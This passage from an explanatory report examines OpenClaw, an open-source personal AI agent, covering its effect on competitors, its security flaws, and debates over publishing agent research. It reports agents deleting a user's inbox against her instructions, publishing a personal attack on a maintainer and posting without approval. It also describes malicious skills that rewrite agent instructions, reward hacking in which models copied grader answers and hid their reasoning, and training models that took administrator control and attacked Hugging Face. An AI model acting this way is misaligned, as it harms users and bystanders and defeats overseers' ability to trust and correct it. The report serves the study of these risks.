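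Some launch dates follow from conference schedules. OpenAI announced Dots at its annual developer conference, Nvidia announced NemoClaw at its GTC conference, and Perplexity announced Personal Computer at its first developer event. Companies normally set conference dates months ahead, so a rival's launch has little influence on the date of an announcement, although it can affect what the company shows.

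This argument explains the dates of Cowork and Dots better than OpenClaw's popularity does, but it explains Muse's less well. In the summer of 2025 Meta had money, staff and a stated goal, and it did not have to wait for a strong model of its own to start, because early versions of Muse ran on Anthropic's models. According to Shah, Meta lacked a clear idea of the product. The argument does not fit NemoClaw. Nvidia might have released similar security software for other agents, but NemoClaw is a package for OpenClaw and could not have existed without it.

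An open release can also bring company launches forward by showing that demand exists. A company that doubts whether anyone wants a personal agent has a good reason to wait, but that doubt is harder to maintain if hundreds of thousands of people struggle through a difficult installation to get one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told his company's conference in March that "every single company" needed an OpenClaw strategy. He was promoting NemoClaw, but other executives could already see that such agents attracted users.

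### Companies' influence on open projects

Companies also affect open projects through trademarks, prices and jobs. Anthropic's complaint about the name "Clawd" took up Steinberger's time and risked confusing new users just as the project was becoming famous, but it did not make OpenClaw less independent.

Anthropic's limits on subscriptions mattered more to users. After the change on 4 April, a flat-rate subscription still covered Cowork, which by then had scheduling and phone access. The change therefore made Anthropic's own agent cheaper to use than the open one. The order of events is equally consistent with an attempt to weaken a competitor and with a response to the high cost of running an always-on agent.

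After one supplier's pricing decision, many OpenClaw users had to either pay more or switch to a model they thought was worse.

When OpenAI hired Steinberger, it gained OpenClaw's founder and main developer. He had talked to several large AI companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*, and Meta reportedly also offered to go into business with him (Gizmodo, 2026). He did not want to build a large company. His next goal was "an agent that even my mum can use", which he thought would require the latest models and research (Mijares Torres, 2026). Independent developers usually cannot use models before they are released.

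OpenAI already sponsored OpenClaw and promised to let Steinberger spend time on it, according to his post quoted in MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*. But Kilo's *OpenClaw founder to OpenAI...now what?* relays users' doubts about who would control the foundation and what would happen if the project's interests conflicted with OpenAI's. Some Reddit users were already calling the project "ClosedClaw".

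The open-source licence prevents OpenAI from taking back code that people already have, and it lets anyone continue that code as a fork. But a fork would not automatically have OpenClaw's name, experienced developers or donors. OpenAI, a major donor to the foundation, can also influence the project through money and staff without owning it. Tencent's full-time maintainers and Microsoft's contributions make the project less dependent on OpenAI, though they give two more large companies a say in its development.

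Hiring an open-source developer may also bring a company's launch forward more directly than competing with them would. Altman said Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents" and expected the work to become central to OpenAI's products. Dots appeared seven and a half months later. It is not publicly known how much Steinberger contributed to them, and OpenAI already wanted to build personal agents before it hired him.

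OpenClaw does not seem to have stalled after Steinberger took the job. He was still involved in March, when The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw* quoted him in support of Nvidia's launch. Version 2.0 drew many new contributors in August. A clearer sign of lost independence would be a decision that helped OpenAI at users' expense, such as making OpenClaw work worse with Claude or leaving out a feature because OpenAI sells it in Dots.

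## What open agents have done to safety practice

Most companies that launched personal agents after OpenClaw gave them tighter limits, so OpenClaw did not set the industry's standard for permissions. But it put an agent with very few limits on many private computers. Because the code was public, outsiders found hundreds of flaws and helped repair them. The project has since added many protections, but it still leaves some of the most important ones off by default.

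### How an open release can weaken a norm

Most companies' agents ask before doing something that is hard to undo, but OpenClaw normally does not. It can run commands on the user's computer without approval prompts, which its documentation describes as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). As more people use software with that default, letting an agent act unsupervised seems more ordinary. Many programmers had already turned off the approval requests in Claude Code, though, so OpenClaw did not start this trend.

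An open release also moves responsibility to the user. Steinberger describes OpenClaw as built for one trusted person per agent, who decides what it may do. That works reasonably well when the only person at risk is the one who chose the settings, but it does not protect people who never agreed to the risk, such as someone whose private messages are in the user's inbox.

Finally, companies can promote their own products as safe by comparing them with the open agent. Axios reported that Perplexity presented its agents at its first developer conference as a more secure alternative to OpenClaw. The entrepreneur who called Anthropic's Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups" said it was "90% more secure", a figure not based on any measurement. This competition rewards companies for adding protections only until their products are visibly safer than OpenClaw, which is a low standard.

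There is little evidence that a company removed a protection because of OpenClaw. The closest case is Meta's Muse, but the pressure to launch reportedly came from Instinct, a commercial rival.

### The deleted emails and the attack on a maintainer

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. She wrote in a post that she then watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026).

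Yue thought her main inbox might have been too large for the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the scaffold had to condense the session's text to keep going, and her instruction to confirm was probably lost. She had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. If the scaffold's code had blocked deletions until she approved them, losing the instruction would not have mattered.

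The evidence for this incident is mostly Yue's own account, and reports differ about the damage. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted a large part of the inbox. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails despite commands to stop.

The second incident harmed someone who was not using OpenClaw. That same month, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. A post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping then appeared on the agent's blog.

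The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces a statement in which the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator had mostly left the agent alone, and often answered its questions about comments with some version of "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

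It is uncertain whether the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh collected its public activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in (The Shamblog). A person could not easily have kept that up, so software was almost certainly running the account, but the operator could have sent it an instruction at any time. Shambaugh, who was the target of the attack, gives his own estimate of a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

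404 Media was more sceptical and wrote of an "alleged AI agent". It compared the case to Moltbook, the social network for agents, where people had produced much of the activity that looked like impressive AI behaviour.

Whether an agent acted alone or an operator directed it matters to anyone designing an agent. A rule that a person must approve each public post would have stopped an agent acting alone, but not an operator who wanted the attack published. Shambaugh argues that the distinction matters less than many people think, because harassment has become easy and hard to trace either way, and for the victim that is true.

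As a precaution, the operator ran the agent in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several suppliers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

### Similar failures inside companies

Companies have had trouble with their own agents too. In March 2026 Meta confirmed to Axios that an in-house agent had posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which reportedly gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information. Meta said it had no evidence that anyone had looked at the data.

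An agent at Amazon Web Services deleted and recreated a live system after someone gave it the wrong permissions, causing a 13-hour outage, according to a Financial Times report cited by Axios.

| Incident | Who ran the agent | What it did | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | An individual user | Deleted or tried to delete emails after she told it to confirm first | Approval rules enforced by code |
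| Attack on Shambaugh | An anonymous operator | Published a personal attack, probably without review | Approval before publishing, if nobody directed it |
| Meta's forum | Meta | Posted bad advice without approval | Approval before posting |
| Amazon outage | Amazon Web Services | Deleted and recreated a live system | Narrower permissions |

All four agents had more freedom than was safe, and none of the failures depended on whether the code was open. Axios describes Meta's agent as similar to OpenClaw, which does not mean Meta built it from OpenClaw's code. A closed agent could have lost Yue's instruction in the same way, because closed agents also condense long sessions.

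Once something had gone wrong, Meta and Amazon knew whose agent was responsible and could change its permissions, while Shambaugh had to study activity records and wait for an anonymous stranger to come forward.

Counting incidents would not show which kind of agent is safer. An OpenClaw user can post about a mishap within minutes, while people outside a company usually hear about an internal failure only if an employee tells a journalist or customers notice an outage.

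### Exposed installations

An OpenClaw installation is exposed if anyone on the internet can reach its control panel. Three security companies published counts of exposed installations within two weeks of each other, and the highest count was six times the lowest.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. The highest figure, over 135,000, comes from the security company SecurityScorecard. Constantinescu (2026) reported it on 12 February in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*.

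Exposure may have grown quickly, but the three counts are not enough to tell by how much. Censys looked for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any that already used the name OpenClaw, which the project had adopted the day before. Cruz counted over 13 days, so that count may include installations that were online only briefly. A reachable control panel may also require a password, so none of these figures is a count of computers an attacker could take over.

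The companies also disagree about the cause of the exposure. Censys points out that OpenClaw accepts connections only from the user's own computer by default, and that its documentation recommends a secure tunnel for remote access, which suggests that users caused the exposure. SecurityScorecard blames defaults that favour convenience. Both can be partly right, because a beginner who wants to reach the agent from elsewhere may choose the quickest method over the recommended one.

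Users could still be attacked even if they kept the control panel off the internet. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned staff and students about a flaw that let a malicious web page steal an access token and run commands through the agent. The attack worked even on installations that accepted only local connections, because the victim's own browser made the connection. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in late January, and the university knew of no confirmed widespread attacks. The security company Oasis then found that a malicious website could guess the gateway's password by trial and error. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw*.

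Even a fix released quickly helps only the people who install it. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can fix it for every customer at once, whereas a forgotten OpenClaw installation may stay vulnerable for months.

### Malicious skills

ClawHub, OpenClaw's public directory, began without automated scanning or a reliable way to verify who had written a skill, and attackers soon took advantage.

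*MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, explains why these skills are harder to spot than ordinary malware. A malicious software package usually runs when someone installs it, but a malicious skill runs while the agent is doing a job, so its instructions can present an attack as part of the work, such as by calling password theft "authentication setup". The paper describes a skill called project-init that needed to run only once. After that, every new session of the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Two other skills rewrote the agent's standing instructions.

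Estimates of how common such skills are range from a fraction of one percent to more than a third.

| Source of the estimate | Malicious skills | Share of the skills examined |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, February 2026 | 341 on ClawHub | Not given |
| Cisco, 2026 | Over 800 on ClawHub | About 20% |
| A study of several public registries | 157 | 0.16% of 98,380 |
| *SoK*, 2026 | Not given | 36.8% |

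The first figure appears in the references of *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026). *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites the next two. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives the last figure, which is by far the highest.

Differing definitions probably explain much of the range. The study of several registries counted a skill only after confirming that it behaved maliciously, a strict test that will miss well-hidden attacks. The 36.8% rate is so far from the others that it may include skills that are merely careless about security. Registry size matters too. If 800 skills made up 20% of ClawHub, it held about 4,000 skills at the time, and a burst of malicious uploads could make up a large share of a directory that small. The same 800 would be little more than 1% of the roughly 62,000 skills that scanners later covered.

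OpenClaw responded by working with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. VirusTotal compares each skill's digital fingerprint with those of known malware, uses a language model to analyse what the skill does, and repeats the scan daily. Fingerprints catch exact copies, but changing a single character of a file gives it a new fingerprint, so analysing what a skill does matters more against a determined attacker.

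Automated scanning is still unreliable. *After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub's growth, found that three security scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. At Cisco's high rate of 20%, about 12,400 of these skills would be malicious. Even if the scanners disagreed on all of those, at least 11,300 of the disagreements would be about harmless skills that some scanner had flagged, assuming each scanner labels a skill either safe or unsafe.

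False alarms create work for honest authors and moderators. OpenClaw says its team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month, and about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills an automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious. Moderators could start by carefully checking the most popular skills, since *After the Party* found that the top 10% received 47% of all downloads. But attackers can inflate download counts, and a skill with few users can still steal their passwords.

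Malicious skills are a problem with open directories more than with open code. A closed agent could use a directory where anyone may publish, and an open project could accept only skills its maintainers have reviewed. Attacks continued despite scanning. In June 2026, CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for EU institutions, described a skill named "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

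### Finding and fixing flaws in public

Open code lets outsiders repair a flaw as well as report it. AISLE, the security company that tested small models on Mythos's findings, used its AI system on OpenClaw for about two weeks in February. The company found 15 of the 73 flaws the project had disclosed by then and helped fix those 15. AISLE was advertising its product, but anyone can check the public disclosures.

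The attention soon became hard to manage. Between 10 January and 30 April, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports, or about 12 a day. It published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Reports labelled critical were the least reliable, and OpenClaw rejected 95 of the 109 it received. Steinberger thinks many people wanted the prestige of finding a flaw in a famous project. He would like researchers to get more credit for fixing a flaw than for filing a frightening report.

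The project itself decides which reports are invalid, and its security policy treats some risky behaviour as expected. Steinberger gives "the agent runs commands" as an example of a worthless complaint, and running commands is indeed the purpose of the software. But under that policy, a researcher who thinks the default settings are too permissive has no flaw to report, so the published total leaves that concern out.

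Steinberger makes a similar objection to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused serious failures. He says they disabled guardrails, gave the agents broad access to the command line and did not isolate them, then presented the results as what users get with the default settings. Part of this objection is weak, because isolation is off by default and commands run on the user's computer without asking for confirmation, according to *The trust boundary*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation. The researchers did go beyond the defaults in other ways, and they let strangers talk to agents designed for one trusted person.

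An independent audit is better evidence than either side's account. The security firm Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw as part of an OpenAI programme and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the developers fixed everything they could act on. Several flaws involved permissions that did not carry over correctly from one step of a job to the next. The auditors also concluded that an agent should keep checking its permissions during a long job, so that a user can stop work under way by withdrawing access.

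Outsiders can test closed agents too, and 18 of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* had a programme for reporting flaws. But outsiders usually cannot read a closed agent's code or fix it themselves, so they depend on the company to do both.

### Safer designs and permissive defaults

OpenClaw offers much better protection now than it did in January 2026. The developers moved functions out of the core program into optional plugins, which leaves attackers less code to target. They also changed how the agent handles passwords and access keys, so these no longer end up in prompts and logs. Users can run the agent's commands in an isolated environment, called a sandbox. By default, sandboxed commands have no network access and cannot change the underlying system files.

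Some of the protections come from companies. Nvidia contributed engineering time and developed OpenShell, the isolated environment that NemoClaw uses and that ordinary OpenClaw users can now choose as their sandbox. NemoClaw's limits on file and network access therefore sit outside the agent, so a malicious email cannot remove them by manipulating the model. OpenClaw users can also run OpenAI's Codex inside OpenClaw, which gives them access to Guardian, a Codex feature that checks individual actions. Small projects such as NanoClaw showed that an agent could run in isolation by default.

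Independent developers have also built protections. Help Net Security's *SecureClaw* (2026) describes an open-source tool from the security firm Adversa AI that checks an installation for 55 possible weaknesses. The tool includes a skill that gives the model 15 rules for safe behaviour and a plugin that enforces restrictions in code. Alex Polyakov, a co-founder of the firm, says a skill is not enough by itself because prompt injection can override it. Yue's instruction failed for a different reason, but it shared the weakness of existing only as text.

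OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, blocks network installations that would expose the software without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. It also introduced shared sessions, in which several people can work with one agent. The developers warn that the controls on who can see or change a session are not a security boundary, so people who share an agent still have to trust each other.

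Version 2.0 also made OpenClaw much easier to install, a change Steinberger had wanted to delay until the software was safe enough for beginners. Yet according to the project's documentation from September, the sandbox and approval prompts are still off by default. Anyone who wants stricter settings has to turn them on, and beginners are less likely than companies to know that they exist.

Better code only partly reduces the risk from an agent with wide permissions. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer says that more access makes these systems both more interesting and more dangerous. OpenClaw's developers can fix a flaw in how it checks passwords, but they cannot easily remove the risk that comes with its autonomy, because people want it to act on its own.

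### Bans, warnings and standards

Many organisations, reportedly including Meta and Google, have told staff not to use OpenClaw. According to the blog of Penligent, a security company, Microsoft's security researchers advised against running it on an ordinary personal or office computer. They classed it as untrusted code with lasting access to the user's accounts.

China's response was mixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* reports that in March government agencies and state-owned companies warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices. A month earlier, thousands of people had attended OpenClaw training run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission. These positions may be compatible, since an official can support experiments and still want to keep the software away from confidential files.

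OpenClaw's own security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, told the magazine that he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unrestricted access to his business, and that no set-up was perfectly secure.

A ban protects an organisation's systems only if employees follow it. It also does not make the software safer for people at home, who have no IT department to warn them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for advice on securing AI agents in January 2026 and began an initiative on agent standards in February. The January request came before OpenClaw was famous, so OpenClaw did not prompt it. The work includes how an agent proves its identity and what authority it has, which would help someone in Shambaugh's position find out who is responsible for an agent. But the institute's standards are generally voluntary, and an anonymous operator could ignore them.

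### What developers disclose about safety

If openness made developers more careful about safety, agents with open scaffolds might come with better safety information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* offers some evidence on this, though its data collection ended on 31 December 2025, so it leaves out OpenClaw.

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents, including isolation, risk assessments, outside testing and known incidents. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes disclosure as "dangerously lagging". A company with an empty entry may still have tested its agent and kept the results private.

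A developer's size and resources seem to matter more than openness. Claude Code, a closed agent, was the only one with information in all eight categories. Two other closed agents, from Manus and Moonshot, had information in only one. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. One of them, OpenAI's Codex, has an open scaffold and was among the three agents with documented outside testing, so a developer can publish a scaffold's code and still report on its safety.

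Eight of the 30 agents had known security incidents or concerns, and none of the eight was among the seven with open scaffolds. This is weak evidence in favour of openness, because if incidents were spread at random, all eight would fall among the closed agents about 8% of the time. The closed agents also include some of the best-known products, which attract more attention from researchers and attackers.

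Companies built most of the seven open agents, so the Index provides little evidence about volunteer projects. The OpenClaw project has been unusually frank about its flaws, with hundreds of published security reports and documentation that describes its weak defaults. Those reports cover faults in the code but do not measure how often the agent makes a harmful mistake, which OpenAI did for Operator before launching it.

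### Clauses about rivals in company frameworks

Some companies have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them. In April 2025, OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which protections its most capable models need. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase them. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

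The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own model would then add little risk. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Neither company is known to have used its clause because of an open release. OpenClaw would be a poor justification, because it is a scaffold for existing models, and the clauses concern models with dangerous abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons. A highly capable open-weight model would be a better justification. In that case, OpenAI could also easily keep its promise to stay more protective than its rival, since the rival could not control downloaded copies.

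### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

A developer that publishes weights has to build most of its protection against misuse into the model before release. Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

Moonshot accepted a worse result on a test that rivals could use for comparison, so openness does not always push developers to release everything they can. The protection was modest, however. The model failed about twice as many hacking tasks as it otherwise would have, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so most of the improvement between the two models still reached the public. Someone with suitable data could also train the downloaded model further to recover some of what Moonshot had left out.

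## Whether early public exposure lowers or raises risk

OpenClaw showed the public what a largely unsupervised agent could do, and how it could go wrong, before most companies sold one. AI safety researchers had already debated whether such exposure helps. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, argued that people should share more information about language model agents even if this sped up AI somewhat. Several of the predictions that he and his critics made can now be checked.

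### Christiano's argument

Christiano wanted researchers to publish the tasks they used to test agents, the results, and frank descriptions of what the agents did well and badly. He accepted that this would sometimes reveal small improvements in agent design.

Christiano thought agents were a comparatively safe way to build powerful AI. An agent like Auto-GPT works through a job in steps that a person can read, so an overseer can see the plan and object to part of it. A good scaffold might also let developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. He was more worried about large models trained to get results by whatever internal process worked, because such a model might learn to deceive its overseers.

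He also saw a danger in neglecting agents. If companies spent billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on agents, a small later investment in agents could cause a sudden jump in ability when the models were already powerful. Work on agents in 2023 would use up some of this capability overhang early.

Christiano was more confident about the value of accurate knowledge. A developer that underestimates its model may not protect it well enough against theft, and governments are more likely to act on demonstrated abilities. He guessed, very roughly, that the benefits of sharing information were five to ten times as large as the downside of faster progress.

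He said he would hesitate to deliberately speed up the development of better agents for the sake of safety. He thought it would be an inefficient way to improve safety, since other developers were already looking for the same improvements.

### The value of a lost day

Suppose someone speeds up AI by one day by improving agents. Everyone loses a day of preparation now. But the improvement also uses up easy progress that someone would have made later, so later progress is slower and gives back r days. If a later day is worth v times as much as a present one, the net effect, in present days, is

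net effect = r × v − 1

Christiano guessed that r was 0.5, though he was sympathetic to values from 0 to 0.9. He put v at about 2 for technical safety work, because he expected that once AI was visibly risky, far more people would work on safety and they would have more realistic systems to study. With r at 0.5 and v at 2, the net effect is zero.

| Days returned later (r) | Net effect if v = 2 | Net effect if v = 3 | Value of v needed to break even |
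|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | None is high enough |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +1.7 | About 1.1 |

The formula shows what the answer depends on, but it cannot show whether speeding up agents was good or bad, because the result varies from a full day lost to most of a day gained within the range he considered reasonable.

Christiano also argued that r must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because if every kind sped up by one day, powerful AI would arrive one day sooner and nobody would get any time back. The value of r is higher for neglected work, which has more room to grow later, and lower for well-funded work. Agents were arguably neglected in 2023. By 2026 the leading companies were spending enormous sums to train models on agent tasks, so by the same reasoning a further improvement now probably gives back much less than half a day. With r at 0.1 and v at 2,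 the net effect is −0.8.

The formula counts only time, so it leaves out any harm agents do in the meantime and anything people learn from watching them. Christiano's case for sharing information therefore depends less on r than on whether better knowledge leads people to take precautions.

### The replies

Critics replied that agents' steps would not stay readable, because they expected companies to train agents end to end, letting a model attempt whole tasks and rewarding it for the result. Defenders of Christiano's view expected this kind of training to improve performance only marginally.

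Another objection was that attention brings investment. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, raised it about her own plan to fund better measurements of what agents could do. She expected the plan to bring superhuman AI closer, for instance by revealing commercial uses that would attract investors, but thought the benefits were larger. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study*, Cotra (2023) reports that she asked 47 senior people working on AI risk about the plan. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

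The survey measures safety researchers' opinions and does not show the effects of such work. Cotra chose whom to ask, and Christiano, her husband, was among those who replied. Her funding excluded projects to build more capable agents, so the respondents were not endorsing the release of something like OpenClaw. One respondent, Oliver Habryka, leaned positive but said he would object if the money funded a $5 million project to train leading models on many different games.

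Nate Soares, who answered "no idea", doubted that a warning would help. He wrote that nobody had a "workable plan" for when dangerous abilities arrived, and that evaluations might create a false sense of security. He preferred to start putting hard limits on AI abilities right away.

In 2023 the programmer Thomas Broadley rebuilt an agent that ARC Evals, the group now called METR, had used to test whether GPT-4 could operate independently. He reports in *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* that his version completed every task the original agents had. He hesitated to publish the code in case it helped people build better agents. A reader suggested a compromise in which he would publish the evaluation but not the most capable agents. AI companies could then test their own models, and researchers could build on the tests.

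Broadley pointed out that any programmer could easily reproduce his code. Another reader answered that this ease of reproduction reduced the benefits of publishing as much as the harms, so it did not show which was larger. Broadley eventually released the agent as part of METR's testing tools.

Publishing an evaluation while withholding the scaffold would achieve less in 2026. Several open scaffolds now perform about as well as AI companies' own on programming tasks, so withholding one more would affect few people. Publishing an evaluation also has a drawback, because developers can train models on similar material.

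### Training for results

The critics were right about how companies would train agents. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes the general method, agentic reinforcement learning, in which a model practises with tools and earns rewards for completing the task or for individual steps. For programming, according to *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), the model typically gets a copy of a real project and a description of a problem. It earns the reward if its solution passes hidden tests, and no person has to judge how it reached that solution.

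This kind of training can encourage reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites METR's finding that leading models were already doing this by June 2025. In one set of METR's tests, the model cheated in 80% of attempts, with or without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt. Christiano's 2023 suggestion that agents might reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking appeared now looks wrong.

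*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a typical case. OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log file, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. Instead, the model found the grading software's answer file and copied the answers in two calls.

Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models that share the same original training. V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples to imitate, took such shortcuts 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, took them 13.9% of the time. The gap appeared in all four kinds of task, though reinforcement learning may not account for all of it because other parts of the models' later training also differed. Simple protections for the tests, such as removing the agent's access to the grader's files, cut the rate of shortcuts by 88% without lowering the success rate.

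Christiano's hope that people could follow an agent's reasoning has held up better. In 72% of the cheating episodes, Thaman found an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning. But companies could easily lose this ability to follow the reasoning. Rogero cites research in which developers penalised models for suspicious reasoning during training, and the models kept cheating but learned to hide the reasoning.

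Readable steps also offer no protection if no one reads them. Rogero, who writes for a research institute that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, describes an incident at OpenAI in 2026. For more than two months, models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It closed the gaps and continued training. Days later, the models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their assigned tasks.

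Cheating rates for the newest models vary by developer and by test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in tests by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, while models from several other developers cheated more than 10% of the time. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate on another benchmark, CheatBench, at 11%. Google's closed Gemini and the open-weight DeepSeek both had rates of 75%, so openness does not seem to explain the differences between models.

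### Cheating and the value of measurements

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure accurately what a model can do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered none of these figures reliable. A government that wanted to base a rule on the model's abilities would have had little reliable evidence of them.

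*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one set of tests it can see and keeps a second set hidden. The visible tests check each feature of a program separately, while the hidden ones combine features as a real user would. If an agent passed 98% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, the 28-point gap would suggest that it had worked towards passing the tests rather than building a usable program. Ordinary mistakes in combining features would also widen the gap, so it is an imperfect measure of cheating. The study found that all the leading agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, and that smaller models had larger gaps.

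Publishing evaluations is still useful, because outsiders learned about these problems from published work. But people who rely on a published score now need to know how the evaluator checked for cheating.

### What OpenClaw's exposure changed

OpenClaw is a useful test of whether exposure leads to precautions. The security experts quoted by Goldman in February 2026 saw it as a preview of systems that businesses would later feel pressure to adopt.

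In March, China's national computer emergency team warned that default or badly chosen settings could expose users to attack, according to MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026). The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore issued its own guidance on 28 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Agency published advisory on cybersecurity risks of OpenClaw*. The agency's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* tells organisations to give agents as little access as possible and to use several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything. It also advises against running the open-source version in critical systems.

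This is roughly the response Christiano hoped for, on a small scale. The advice would help with agents in general, but it is aimed at users and does not require developers to change anything.

The attention also brought investment, as his critics had expected. Adversa AI reports that Chinese subsidies for businesses building on OpenClaw were as high as 5 million yuan, and that China later barred the software from banks.

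OpenClaw's effect on company precautions is harder to identify, because OpenAI had restricted Operator a year before OpenClaw became famous. NemoClaw is the clearest example of a precaution that OpenClaw caused. The most drastic government action of the year, the June order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, concerned the models' abilities rather than the permissions people give to agents.

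### The case for openness

By 2026 the policy debate was mostly about open-weight models, which are much harder to reproduce than agent software. *Model Panic*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that restricting a model controls who can use it but does not stop its abilities from spreading. As evidence, it says that the companies AISLE and Vidoc reproduced Mythos's security findings with older open-weight models.

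That claim overstates what both tests showed, since Vidoc used closed models and AISLE had already picked out the faulty functions. R Street's general point is sounder for abilities that many models already have.

R Street also compares open models to the Linux operating system, which runs most of the world's web servers and is reliable partly because anyone can inspect and repair it. The comparison works well for OpenClaw, since outsiders found and fixed many of its flaws, but less well for a model, because nobody can read billions of numerical weights and find the faulty one.

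AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues more cautiously that governments should allow powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce at lower cost. It adds that others besides model developers can provide protection. For example, banks can block suspicious payments and suppliers can control dangerous materials. Without capable open models, it warns, businesses and public agencies would have to rent essential technology from a few companies and could not properly inspect it.

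Later events have undermined part of this argument. The essay claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave criminals a negligible advantage. Eight months later, Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability.

Hugging Face's response to the attack in July gave supporters of openness their best example. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents. It first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The analysis did not send the stolen passwords and keys in the records outside the company's systems.

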